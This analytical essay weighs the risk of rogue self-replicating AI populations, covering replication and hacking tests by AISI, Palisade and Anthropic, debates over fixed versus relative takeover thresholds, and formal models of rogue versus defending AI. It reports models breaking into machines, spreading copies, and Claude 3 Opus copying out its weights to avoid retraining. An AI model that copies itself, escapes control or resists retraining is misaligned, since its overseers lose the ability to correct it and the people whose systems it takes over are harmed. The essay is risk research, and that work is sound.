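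The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but that score counts a task as passed if any one of ten attempts succeeds. A model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would therefore pass about half its tasks. Allowing ten attempts is reasonable for an agent that nobody is monitoring, but much too generous if the first failed attempt would set off an alarm.

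AISI later reported results for seven models, which were good at obtaining computing power, for example by finding their way around a cloud provider's website, but struggled to set up copies and keep access. In one of the harder tasks, an agent must deploy a copy of itself on another machine, and the copy is then tested on whether it can do the same. AISI does not claim that a model that passes every component could replicate from start to finish. If four stages each succeeded 60% of the time, independently, the whole sequence would succeed only 13% of the time.

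AISI found that models' success rate at replication rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but it saw no model attempt to replicate spontaneously. Other researchers have got models to try by giving them a reason. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, one group found that more than half of the models it tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure. In another experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Models' inclination to replicate therefore depends heavily on circumstances, and a threshold based on capability alone doesn't account for it.

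### Breaking in as well as copying

Palisade's experiment was the first to combine breaking into a machine with copying a model onto it. An agent started on one machine and had to break into a second, transfer a model and the software that runs it, and start the new copy. Palisade ran more than a thousand trials and counted one as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Successes, excluding refusals | Successes, all runs |
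|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (downloadable) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (downloadable) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

Some of the models often refused the task, and the paper's headline figures exclude those runs. This is right for measuring what a model can do, and for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safety training. GPT-5.4 is available only through OpenAI, so the lower figure, which counts refusals as failures, better predicts what would happen if someone simply asked. The samples are also small. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20%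 to 50%.

Only the downloadable models replicated their own weights. An agent running on Claude or GPT had no access to its weights, so the researchers had it install a copy of the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead. Such an agent could start a population of weaker agents but could not reproduce its own abilities. The smaller downloadable models reproduced all of theirs, using a single data-centre chip that rents for one or two dollars an hour.

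Copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India without human help, exploiting a different weakness each time. The researchers then stopped it. In more systematic tests, the larger Qwen model succeeded 19% of the time at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. An agent with one try at each step would complete all three about once in a thousand attempts.

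Even these low success rates would let a population grow if targets were plentiful. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, each success adds one agent, so the success rate only has to exceed the removal rate. A copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, which corresponds to losing about 0.3% of the population an hour. A 6% success rate is twenty times that. But a population that doubled every hour would pass ten billion copies in 34 hours, so the supply of suitable computers would soon limit its growth.

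The experiment is least informative on this point. Each target had one easy weakness and none of a real company's usual defences, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. The target also needed a powerful chip, which few machines on the public internet have. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that finding such machines is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected a much less frightening result in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

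Experts also pointed to the size of the models. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, and moving that much data across a monitored network would probably look suspicious, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Palisade replies that large transfers are routine in companies that work with AI. That is true, but those companies are also the most likely to monitor how their expensive chips are used.

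### Small models on cheap devices

If powerful machines are scarce, a rogue AI population might try to run on weak ones. William Zhou and Daniel Freeman, of the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous capabilities in AI, published a study of this possibility on 12 October 2026. They bought 15 unbranded Android TV boxes for about $55 each and divided a 26-billion-parameter Google model among them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of one. Zhou and Freeman also found that a 9-billion-parameter model could get an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

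Neither result involved spreading. To test that, Zhou and Freeman built a closed network of eight simulated Android devices that anyone on the network could access without a password. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model made by the Chinese company Zhipu, spread to all eight devices in four of five trials and to seven in the other. No other downloadable model they tested completed the sequence. Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success because they had made breaking in trivial, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports.

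GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it can't run on a TV box. It ran on a separate server and installed an 8-billion-parameter model on each device. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* therefore concludes that the study has not shown a small model replicating by itself. A population of this kind would depend on a server that defenders could switch off.

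Models small enough to run on the devices made too many mistakes when they had to combine all the steps. Giving a small model access to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger one, did not help because the small model could not identify the right questions. But when each copy left advice for the next, the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, according to Infobae's *Gusanos de IA que viven en electrodomésticos* (2026). This is a modest form of the pooling in Crawley and Tanaka's model, since later copies did better even though the underlying AI model had not changed.

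Anthropic projects that a model of about 30 billion parameters will be able to complete the sequence by the end of 2026. The projection extrapolates from how small models have improved on a general index of AI capability, which Zhou and Freeman describe as only an approximate guide. It estimates when a small model will match GLM-5.2 on an easy test, and is much less useful for predicting when one could get past real security.

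Slow copying would still be a serious handicap. At the measured rate, the Google model would need 71 to 150 hours to set up each new copy, whereas ordinary malware can do its work in seconds. A population that grows this slowly is exposed to routine clean-up. Of the infections in Mirai, an earlier network of hijacked devices, 74% disappeared within 14 days even when nobody notified the owners, and 92% did when internet providers quarantined infected customers. At the 74% rate, a single device has a 75% chance of still being infected after 71 hours. A model spread over 15 devices needs all of them, and the chance that all 15 stay infected that long is about 1%.

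This rough calculation assumes that devices drop out independently and that the population keeps no spares, and a better-designed infection might survive the restarts that remove many others. Still, the calculation suggests that agents that pass a laboratory test of replication are some way from being able to sustain a population. Keeping spare copies of each part would help the agents survive, but would require more devices and more network traffic. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes the resulting trade-off between stealth and speed, which favours defenders.

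Zhou and Freeman also discuss other routes. A more capable model might break into data centres, although The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that the experiments did not demonstrate this. Agents could also run on commercial AI services with stolen credentials. They would not copy any weights, so a test of weight-copying would not detect this ability. The study recommends making devices harder to infect while preparing for "a world where they are here to stay". Infobae points out that Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in presenting downloadable ones as the risk, though this does not invalidate the experiment.

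### The botnet warning

A month before this study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a much larger claim. In an essay calling for slower AI development, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and that this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. He was extrapolating from the Hugging Face incident to a swarm that was equally misaligned but more capable. In 2024 he had told an interviewer that models might be able to "replicate and survive in the wild" sometime between 2025 and 2028, as Futurism's *Anthropic CEO Says That by Next Year, AI Models Could Be Able* reports.

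John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, considered the takeover scenario unrealistic because the most capable models need large data centres to run. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, he said that evidence of models replicating on other systems would make the fear more realistic. Palisade had published some such evidence in May, but only for models much weaker than the ones he had in mind. His objection therefore still holds as the narrower claim that no current agent is both highly capable and easy to host.

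Vishal Misra of Columbia University told CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that "diversity is a defense", because the internet's millions of routers come from different manufacturers and run different software, so an attacker has no single system to compromise. This is a strong argument against the threat of conventional worms, which are written for particular devices. It is weaker against an agent that can figure out an unfamiliar machine on its own, as the 9-billion-parameter model did on eight types of hardware. But that test involved setting up software rather than breaking in, so it is only partial evidence against his argument.

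Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports two replies to the October study. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", and denied that running a small model on cheap televisions amounts to a security crisis. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it reasonable to consider the scenario after the events of the summer. She would not treat it as a prediction, because nobody yet knows how likely it is: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

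Martin is right about the experiment, because two million such boxes would provide roughly a few dozen H100-equivalents, which could not take over the internet. But Amodei's warning depends on whether much more capable agents could get into well-protected systems, rather than TV boxes, and stay there. Neither Palisade nor Anthropic has tested this. His period runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to call the warning wrong. An attack also need not affect the whole internet to be a disaster, as Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News.

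### When a model passes and no catastrophe follows

Models have now crossed thresholds for biological help, hacking and replication, and no catastrophe has followed. The original replication threshold was probably too low. Models that could copy themselves when given access to a machine have been freely available since 2024, yet Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed rogue population in 2026. The same conclusion may not hold for the other thresholds.

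The test conditions explain the absence of a rogue AI population better than safeguards do, since anyone can download the Qwen models and strip out their tendency to refuse. In the tests, the researchers supplied unprotected targets and, in Palisade's case, the powerful chips as well. It may also matter that so few people or agents have tried. Weak laboratory targets are only part of the explanation, because the agents in the Hugging Face incident broke into a real company's servers, but OpenAI was still running those agents.

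The same reasoning does not apply to weapons or to GPT-6 Astra. Companies apply extra safeguards when a model reaches these levels, so if no harm follows, outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards worked or the threshold was too cautious. Very few people have also had access to Astra's full hacking abilities, and only for a very short time.

A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence against a small annual risk. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a certain capability brings a 5% annual chance of catastrophe or none at all. After a year without a catastrophe, they should still give the dangerous possibility a probability of 49%, and after five years 44%. If the dangerous possibility were a 50% annual chance instead, one such year would lower its probability to 33%. The record so far is therefore evidence against predictions of disaster soon after a threshold was crossed, but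 hardly any evidence against predictions of a small continuing risk.

Better replication tests would be more informative than more waiting. To pass, a model would have to find its own target devices, get past the security they normally have, copy its own weights onto them, and keep its numbers up while defenders removed copies at a realistic rate. A model that passed could probably sustain a population that people could not remove, at least against the defences used in the test.

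## The case for a relative threshold

Supporters of a relative threshold accept that a rogue AI population could be very hard to eliminate, but they doubt that survival alone would make it powerful. To take over, it would have to overcome governments and companies that start with far more computers, money and AI, and that keep improving.

### The 2024 debate about replication

In May 2024, the two sides argued about this under an AI Alignment Forum post, *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024). Segerie warned of agents that copy themselves and also adapt, for example by altering their own weights slightly so that defenders no longer recognise the files. An agent that reliably earns more than the rent on a chip, say a dollar an hour, can pay for its own upkeep and for further copies. Segerie expected growth to level off eventually, but he compared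 the survivors to an endemic virus because the original files would stay on file-sharing networks and a single hidden copy could restart the population. Selection would then favour the agents that were best at protecting themselves and competing for resources. He put the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60% once agents could adapt fully.

This amounts to a fixed threshold of skill. A critic replied in the comments that such agents would live at the fringes of society and constantly have to evade people trying to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading laboratories, with far less compute. If they grew large enough to spend a lot of money, they would have to fool the police and anyone else who might notice.

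The critic conceded that a superintelligence could do all of this, but doubted that an AI around or slightly above human level could. Such agents could keep up with the laboratories only if they were extremely good at replicating or improving themselves, or if the laboratories slowed down a great deal. The critic was more worried about the millions of AI systems that people install on purpose, some of them to do sensitive work such as AI research. The critic thought that replication tests began as a convenient benchmark, because the ability to replicate roughly tracks more dangerous abilities and is easier to measure, and that people later mistook replication for the threat itself.

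The critic imagined the United States and China racing to build a weapon far more destructive than a nuclear bomb. North Korea's weapons programme might cause trouble, but it would fall further behind as the American and Chinese programmes advanced.

Another commenter was less reassured, arguing that if agents could already replicate, they would need only moderate skill at improving themselves for the situation to look frightening. They would also have a vast supply of fairly skilled labour, which no human organisation has ever had. The laboratories would have the same kind of labour, and the commenter did not know which side would gain more from it. The critic answered that a larger workforce is easier to detect and shut down, and that it is much easier to stop criminals from buying compute than to stop the crimes that pay for it.

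### Hard to remove and still small

Another participant had thought through how agents might get chips. The agents could recruit people to buy graphics cards in shops, order hardware through intermediaries, or set up fake AI companies. They could then run the chips in ordinary office buildings or with hosting firms that do little to check their customers. If they split into dozens or hundreds of independent cells, the police might never find them all, just as governments have rarely eliminated insurgent groups or hacker networks. Someone else in the discussion had rented 24 H100s the week before without any identity check.

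The same participant thought that roughly human-level agents might be difficult to shut down completely, even if the world made a concerted effort. But this did not mean the agents could obtain 5% of the world's AI chips, or as many as a well-funded company could. The participant expected their position to get worse as manufacturers and governments took more care over who received new chips. The participant also distinguished the skills needed to survive from the ability to take over.

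Surviving would take far less compute than holding a 5% share. The participant estimated that a very large model of about ten terabytes would need around 160 H100s, and that an ordinary data-centre network would be just about fast enough to connect them. In the invented world of 10 million H100-equivalents, 300 hidden cells of that size would hold 48,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the total. A 5% share would take 500,000 chips in more than 3,000 cells. At one or two dollars an hour for each chip, renting them would cost between $4 billion and $9 billion a year.

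Smaller models would need fewer chips per cell, making each cell easier to hide. But the total cost of a 5% share would stay the same, and somebody would have to receive that money. A population might well hide 300 cells from the police but be unable to hide spending on that scale.

### The compute handicap

Competition between AI companies gives some idea of what a shortage of compute does. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as two Chinese companies, Minimax and Zhipu, combined, and that the gap is even wider for OpenAI. Companies with less compute find it harder to run experiments, train bigger models and serve many users, though they can partly make up for this by using their compute more efficiently. Zhipu made GLM-5.2, the downloadable model that did best in Anthropic's test of spreading between devices, so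 a company can evidently build capable models with far less compute than its competitors.

A rogue AI population would face a much larger disadvantage than Zhipu does. Zhipu can buy chips openly, hire engineers and sell its services to anyone, but the agents would have to hide all of this and replace any machines that defenders took from them. They would also have to divide their compute between research, earning money and hiding, while a laboratory's customers pay for the compute it spends on them.

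Rogue agents might not need to do their own research. Segerie replied to the critic that open-source developers would do much of it for them, by finding ways to shrink models and run them across many machines. The population could then improve as fast as downloadable models do, with almost no research budget. This weakens the claim that the agents would fall steadily further behind. But it doesn't help them catch up, because defenders can download the same improvements and also have unreleased frontier systems.

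Rogue agents are also at a disadvantage in earning money. In Segerie's example, an agent survives if it can earn more than the dollar an hour it pays for its chip. But if lawful companies can rent the same chip and run the same model, competition between them will push the price of the model's work down towards a dollar an hour. A rogue agent would get the same price but would also have to pay for intermediaries, concealment and lost machines. An agent that could easily support itself when few others had its skills might therefore fail to cover its costs once millions of lawful copies offered the same service.

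Lawful companies don't compete with rogue AI agents for the proceeds of crime. But an agent's income from crime would still depend on how well its victims could protect themselves, and human criminals with their own AI would look for the same victims. How much a given skill earns therefore depends partly on what others can do, even if the question is only whether the rogue population survives.

### Capability relative to other agents

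One forum commenter who is sceptical of AI takeover applies this reasoning to all rogue agents, human or artificial. On this view, an agent's chance of gaining control of the world depends mostly on its capability relative to other agents, not on its absolute capability. The danger is then that one group quickly becomes far more capable than everyone else. The commenter thinks this is very unlikely, and guesses that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is about one in a million per year.

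That guess does not follow from the relative view. Byrnes, for example, expects a new kind of AI to gain an enormous lead within two years, which is the concentration that the sceptic considers improbable. Someone who accepted both the relative view and Byrnes's forecast would conclude that the danger was very high.

The sceptic is optimistic because they expect AI systems to specialise, as people do. To gain control of the world, an agent would have to beat nearly all other agents at strategy, hacking, persuasion, weapons research and running large organisations, and no person comes close to being the best at all of these. Another commenter objected that general-purpose models tend to improve at everything together, as they did from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A rogue population could also include its own specialists, so specialisation protects defenders only if their specialists are better or more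 numerous. Defenders with more compute should be able to run more of them.

Suppose that whenever a rogue AI appears, a thousand trustworthy AIs, each equally capable, are ready to stop it. If the rogue AI and its opponents all become ten times more capable, the rogue AI is no closer to winning. This argument for a relative threshold assumes that greater capability doesn't help attackers more than defenders. If it did, the rogue AI could become more likely to win even though it was still outnumbered a thousand to one.

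*Defining dangerous AI*, a paper on existential risk, develops a formal version of a similar idea. It argues that the usual concept of AGI is a poor way to identify the most dangerous systems, because it leaves out how other agents affect what a system can do. It instead proposes "power-intelligence", a measure of how much influence an agent can exert across a class of similar environments that contain other agents. A dangerous AI has high power-intelligence and has relationships with other agents, such as competition, that might give it reasons to harm them.

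Another relation in the paper is dependence, such as an AI's reliance on the human industry that keeps it running. Testing the AI by itself would reveal neither competition nor dependence.

### Copying an opponent's strategy

Agents with a small share of the world's resources might discover a better way to grow. The usual answer relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano put forward in 2019. Under this assumption, one group can copy another's strategy for gaining influence, so each group should be able to keep a share of influence roughly equal to its share of resources. Defenders who begin with 99% of the world's resources could then keep their lead by adopting the ideas that worked for others, even if they didn't think of them first.

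Suppose a rogue population has 1% of the world's compute and finds a way to triple its compute every year, while everyone else's grows 2.5-fold a year. If the defenders adopt the method after a year, the population's share stops rising at 1.2%. If they never do, its share passes 10% in the fourteenth year. A faster method, such as the secret self-improvement in the earlier example, would give the defenders less time to copy it.

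The assumption that defenders can copy rogue agents' methods fails if those methods stay secret. Defenders may also know a method but be unable to use it because it is illegal or would hurt them. For example, rogue agents could gain by threatening to release a pathogen, but governments could not restore the balance by making the same threat, because a pathogen does not harm software. Copying works better for methods of producing things, such as designing chips or running models cheaply, than for methods of destroying them.

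EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, uses the assumption in one of its models but treats it as weak evidence. It points out that a small group might live off a larger one. For example, the small group could poison the data that other developers use to train their models, so that the new models pick up unwanted behaviour. This can take far fewer resources than building a model. The larger group can't benefit by copying the method, which is worthwhile only when the victim has far more resources than the attacker. However, a small group also has to work in secret and gets less help from people. EleutherAI found no firm basis for saying which effect is larger.

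### When all AIs act together

In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky supports his claim that AIs of roughly human ability could outnumber people by estimating how many copies there would be. He assumes that training the first such system would take 10^30 operations, around the year 2036. Running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second, so the same amount of compute could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could instead use it to run roughly 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's five billion or so people of working age, and Karnofsky gives a range of 5% to 10%.

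Both inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines, and both are very uncertain. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in that report's central estimate. If he changed only that input to the central estimate, there would be 30 million copies, or 0.6% of the working-age population. He notes that using the central estimates throughout would strengthen his conclusion but put the event further in the future.

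Even 300 million workers would be a small minority, so the argument also depends on the AI population growing. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware, and find ways to run more copies on the same chips. Karnofsky thinks this could quickly lead to billions of AIs, with an economy at least as large as the human one. At that point, people would face opponents of similar skill in similar or greater numbers. The threshold is relative because, in his view, the danger depends on "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans".

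The essay assumes that AI systems everywhere coordinate against people, including those people rely on for help, so it is a poor guide to what an escaped minority could do. If 1% of the 300 million copies escaped and the rest kept working for their owners, three million rogue copies would face 297 million others and five billion people. The rogue copies would make up less than 0.06% of the combined workforce.

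Karnofsky considers the objection that AI systems belonging to many different companies and governments would keep one another in check. He replies that this wouldn't help if the systems preferred to cooperate with each other. Such changes of allegiance matter a great deal under a relative threshold, because each one weakens the defenders and strengthens the rogue population. If a rogue population had 1% of total power and 5% of the defenders' power went over to it, its share would rise to almost 6%. Recruiting systems that others have already paid for might be much easier than acquiring half a million chips. This supports the critic's view in the 2024 debate that AI systems inside important institutions are more worrying than those outside.

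An appendix to the essay considers the opposite situation, where people are cautious and let human-level AI use only a tiny part of the world's compute. Karnofsky thinks a single escaped AI could then be very dangerous. It could break into enough servers to run a few copies, recruit some human allies and rent more machines, with few other AIs competing for them. He borrows Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The escaped AI would be more dangerous than the equally capable AIs in the main argument because there would be so few AIs on the other side.

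### A model of competing shares

A 2026 model by David Johnston at EleutherAI tracks the shares of two kinds of AI labour as AI takes over building new AI. Cooperative labour helps people oversee and correct future systems, while uncooperative labour makes this harder. Both kinds tend to pass this trait on to the systems they help build.

The main quantities, with simplified symbols, are these:

| Symbol | Meaning | Central estimate |
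|---|---|---|
| u | Uncooperative share of AI labour | 5% at the start |
| h | Human labour divided by AI labour | 5 at the start, falling towards 0 |
| k | Leakage, the fraction of human and cooperative work that accidentally produces uncooperative AI | 0.062 |
| r | How well uncooperative labour reproduces itself, compared with cooperative labour | 1 |
| f | Fraction of uncooperative production that developers detect and fix | 28% at the start |

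In each period, the new uncooperative labour is (1 − f) × (k(1 − u) + kh + ru). The three terms in the second bracket stand for leakage from cooperative AI, leakage from people, and self-reproduction, in that order. The model divides the new uncooperative labour by all new production, and the uncooperative share moves towards that ratio. The model sets r to 1 partly because of the strategy-stealing assumption.

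At the start, uncooperative labour makes up about 5% of new production, so its share hardly changes. As AI labour grows, the human contribution becomes proportionally smaller, and uncooperative systems have more influence over their successors. If h fell to zero while everything else stayed the same, uncooperative labour would make up about 8% of new production, and its share would begin to rise. As that share rises, more work also goes into evading detection, so f falls. The uncooperative share settles at about 25%. At that level, developers fix only about 19% of uncooperative production, and the remaining 81% is just enough to keep the share constant.

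On the central path, the share passes 10% when AI does ten times as much work as people, about 1.4 years after they did equal amounts. EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high-risk, but calls its choice of this line "somewhat arbitrary". The equations don't change at 10%. The line roughly marks where the model stops being reliable, since a larger uncooperative group might sabotage or capture cooperative systems, and the cooperative side might run out of capacity to suppress it. The model therefore does not estimate the share at which a takeover becomes possible.

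The central result is also sensitive to the model's assumptions. When Johnston varied the uncertain quantities together, the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of the simulated futures. Either halving the leakage or tripling the monitoring effort would bring the central case below 10%. The model treats all present misbehaviour as able to propagate itself, which EleutherAI says is not true today. If only a tenth of it could, the uncooperative share would end up around 1.5%. But the model also holds its rates constant, and brief periods that favour uncooperative AI could do lasting damage. When Johnston let the rates fluctuate strongly, with occasional extreme swings, the proportion of futures that stayed below 10% dropped to 20%.

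The model describes AI development inside companies and laboratories, not populations that have escaped. An AI can count as uncooperative while still on its developer's servers, and its work is building new AI rather than renting chips or fighting defenders. The 25% figure is therefore not a forecast of how much of the world's AI might go rogue.

Johnston found that lowering the initial share from 5% did not change where the central path ended. The long-run share depended instead on how fast each side reproduced and how well one detected the other. Something similar could hold for rogue populations. If so, a population with 0.1% of world compute and a lasting growth advantage would be more dangerous than one with 2% whose share was shrinking. The best relative threshold might then combine a population's share with how fast that share is changing.

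The compute handicap matters for the same reason. In the model, uncooperative labour stays below 10% if it reproduces about 30% less effectively than cooperative labour. EleutherAI saw no strong reason to expect such a large disadvantage inside a laboratory, where both kinds of AI run on the same machines. A disadvantage of that size is much more plausible outside, where agents have to hide and pay for their own chips. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that escaped agents would find it harder to gain a large share than uncooperative agents that never leave.

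### Small populations and mass harm

The main objection to a relative threshold is that a rogue AI population with a tiny share of the world's power could still kill a great many people, as in Bostrom's story of the easily made bomb. The objection is largely correct about mass harm, but takeover needs a separate threshold. A supporter of the relative view can therefore accept a fixed threshold for mass harm and keep a relative one for takeover.

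North Korea, which the critic cited as a power too weak to matter much, supports this reply better than it supports the original argument. It is in no position to rule the world, but it has nuclear weapons and could kill millions of people, and much stronger states have not managed to disarm it. *AI could defeat all of us combined* similarly argues that AIs with a protected base might become destructive enough that governments would hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. A rogue population in that position would be lethal and very hard to remove, even if it were not close to taking over.

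The two thresholds can still affect each other, because an attack that killed enough people would also change the balance of power. A population with 1% of total power would rise to only about 2% if it destroyed half of the defenders' power and lost none of its own. To reach 10%, it would have to destroy 91% of the defenders' power. It would probably lose some of its own power too, because it depends on the same industry as its victims. But if s*, the share needed for takeover, were as low as 2%, a single attack that destroyed half of the defenders' power would be enough.

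## Whether defence grows with the defenders' resources

A rogue AI population that needs only a small, fixed amount of power to cause a disaster stays dangerous however rich the defenders become. But if the power needed rises with the defenders' resources, the population has to grow as well to remain a threat. Much of the dispute between fixed and relative thresholds is about which case is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ between hacking, disease, persuasion and physical force.

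### What an attack costs

A simple formula illustrates the difference:

R* = k·D^e

Here R* is the power an attacker needs to succeed, and D is the defenders' power. The constant k sets the initial requirement, and the exponent e sets how quickly it rises as the defenders' power grows. Suppose the defenders have 100 units of power and an attacker needs 10 to succeed. The defenders' power then grows 100-fold, to 10,000 units.

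| e | Growth in the cost of the attack | New cost | Share of total power needed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10 | 9.1%, then 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100 | 9.1%, then 1% |
| 1 | 100-fold | 1,000 | 9.1%, then 9.1% |

If e is 0, the threshold is a fixed amount of power. If e is 1, it is a fixed ratio, and the relative rule holds exactly. Values in between partly support both sides. At 0.5, the attack gets harder as the defenders gain power, but the share of total power it requires keeps falling. A population that kept a constant 2% of total power would start with about 2 units, far too few to attack, and end with about 204, twice what it would need by then.

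Scholars of international security have long discussed the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed for each unit the defender spends. One of them, Sean Lynn-Jones, gave the example of a state that must spend $3 million to defeat a neighbour that has spent $1 million, a balance of 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that under this definition the state would need $6 million against $2 million, and so on at every scale, which amounts to assuming that e is 1. If e is 0.5, a balance measured today will no longer hold once both sides have grown.

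### Turning resources into a chance of winning

The cost formula treats success as all or nothing. A contest success function instead converts two sides' resources into each side's chance of winning. Economists use these functions for lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns as well as wars. In the most common version, the ratio form, the rogue population's chance is:

p = R^m / (R^m + D^m)

The exponent m measures how strongly the outcome favours the larger side. A population with 1% of total power has a 1% chance of winning if m is 1, and about a 0.01% chance if m is 2. If m is 0.5, perhaps because luck matters a lot, its chance is about 9%.

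If both sides' resources grow 100-fold, p stays the same, because only the ratio matters. To have a 10% chance, the population always needs a ninth of the defenders' power if m is 1, or a third if m is 2. Using the ratio form therefore means assuming that e = 1, and so that the threshold is relative.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared it with a difference form, in which the gap between the two sides matters:

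p = 1 / (1 + exp(b(D − R)))

The constant b sets how much each unit of the gap in resources affects the chance of winning. With b at 0.04, one of the values Hirshleifer used, a population with 1 unit against the defenders' 99 has about a 2% chance. With 10 units against 990, the same ratio, its chance is about one in a hundred million billion. To have a 10% chance, it needs 45 units against 100 or 945 against 1,000, so it must come closer to parity as both sides grow. Large defenders are therefore much safer under the difference form than under the ratio form.

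Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit fights on a uniform battlefield, where both sides are fully informed and weapons stay effective. He thought the difference form suited fights with refuges, poor information and victors who get tired or distracted. A rogue population that hides on other people's computers sounds more like the second kind. He preferred the difference form there because finding and taking all the spoils is hard for the winner, so the loser rarely loses everything. In his model, p can also be the share of the prize that each side ends up with. For a rogue population, that share might be some stolen machines that nobody bothers to look for, which would help it survive but wouldn't amount to a takeover.

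Both functions count only the resources that each side commits to the fight. With the ratio form, neither side ever gives up completely, because even a tiny effort wins everything against no effort. With the difference form, a side may give up. In one of Hirshleifer's examples of this form, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66, and the second spends nothing but still keeps nearly 7% of the prize. Governments might similarly tolerate a small rogue population if hunting down the last copies cost more than those copies stole. How much of their AI the defenders could commit is a separate question.

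### When numbers outweigh quality

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, tried in 1916 to describe what happens during a fight, which Hirshleifer's functions don't do. He proposed two laws about how armies wear each other down.

The linear law describes spearmen who can each fight only one opponent at a time, and soldiers who fire blindly into an area where the enemy is hiding. Under this law, a side's strength is the number of its fighters multiplied by their quality, meaning how many opponents each can disable in a given time. A side with 1% of the total fighters is outnumbered 99 to 1, so its fighters must be 99 times as good to match the other side.

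The square law describes aimed fire from a distance, where many fighters can shoot at the same target. If each rogue fighter disables α opponents an hour and each defender disables δ, the two sides lose fighters at these rates:

dD/dt = −αR and dR/dt = −δD

Under these equations, αR² − δD² stays constant throughout the battle. The sides are evenly matched when αR² equals δD², so a side with 1% of all the fighters needs each of them to be 99², or 9,801, times as good. The ratio is squared because the larger side both fires 99 times as many shots and has 99 times as many fighters to absorb return fire. Some analysts of modern warfare use an exponent of 1.5 as a compromise, which would make the figure about 985.

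Both laws assume that losses build up gradually, that neither side receives reinforcements and that everyone keeps fighting until the end. AI agents could break all three assumptions. For example, a side with spare chips can replace a deleted copy within minutes. The square law is most plausible if many defending agents can attack the same intruder at once. If each agent only fights intruders on its own machine, the linear law fits better. The laws also show how large a lead in quality a tiny population would need to take over, as Byrnes argues it could. If he is right about how far superintelligence would surpass everyone else's AI, a factor of 99 might be possible.

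Hidden fighters change the result because they can aim while their opponents search blindly. *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* adapts the equations to this case and shows that guerrillas who choose their tactics well can defeat regular troops who are superior in numbers and weapons. The regulars can still win if they choose suitable weapons, tactics and group sizes. However, successful campaigns against guerrillas have needed many regulars for each guerrilla, and that ratio is very hard to reduce.

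Suppose R rogue copies hide among V computers. Each of D defending agents searches one computer a day, and each rogue copy disables one defending agent a day. The defenders then eliminate rogue copies at a rate of DR/V a day, and the two sides are evenly matched when R = D²/2V. For a fixed number of computers, the number of rogue copies the defenders can match therefore grows with the square of the number of defenders. With a million computers, 10,000 defending agents are evenly matched with 50 rogue copies.

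If the defenders increase their searchers tenfold, the population needs 100 times as many copies, so e is 2. But if the number of computers also grows tenfold, the population needs only ten times as many copies, and e is back to 1. A growing economy increases both the number of agents defenders can use to search and the number of computers where intruders can hide.

### Many attempts

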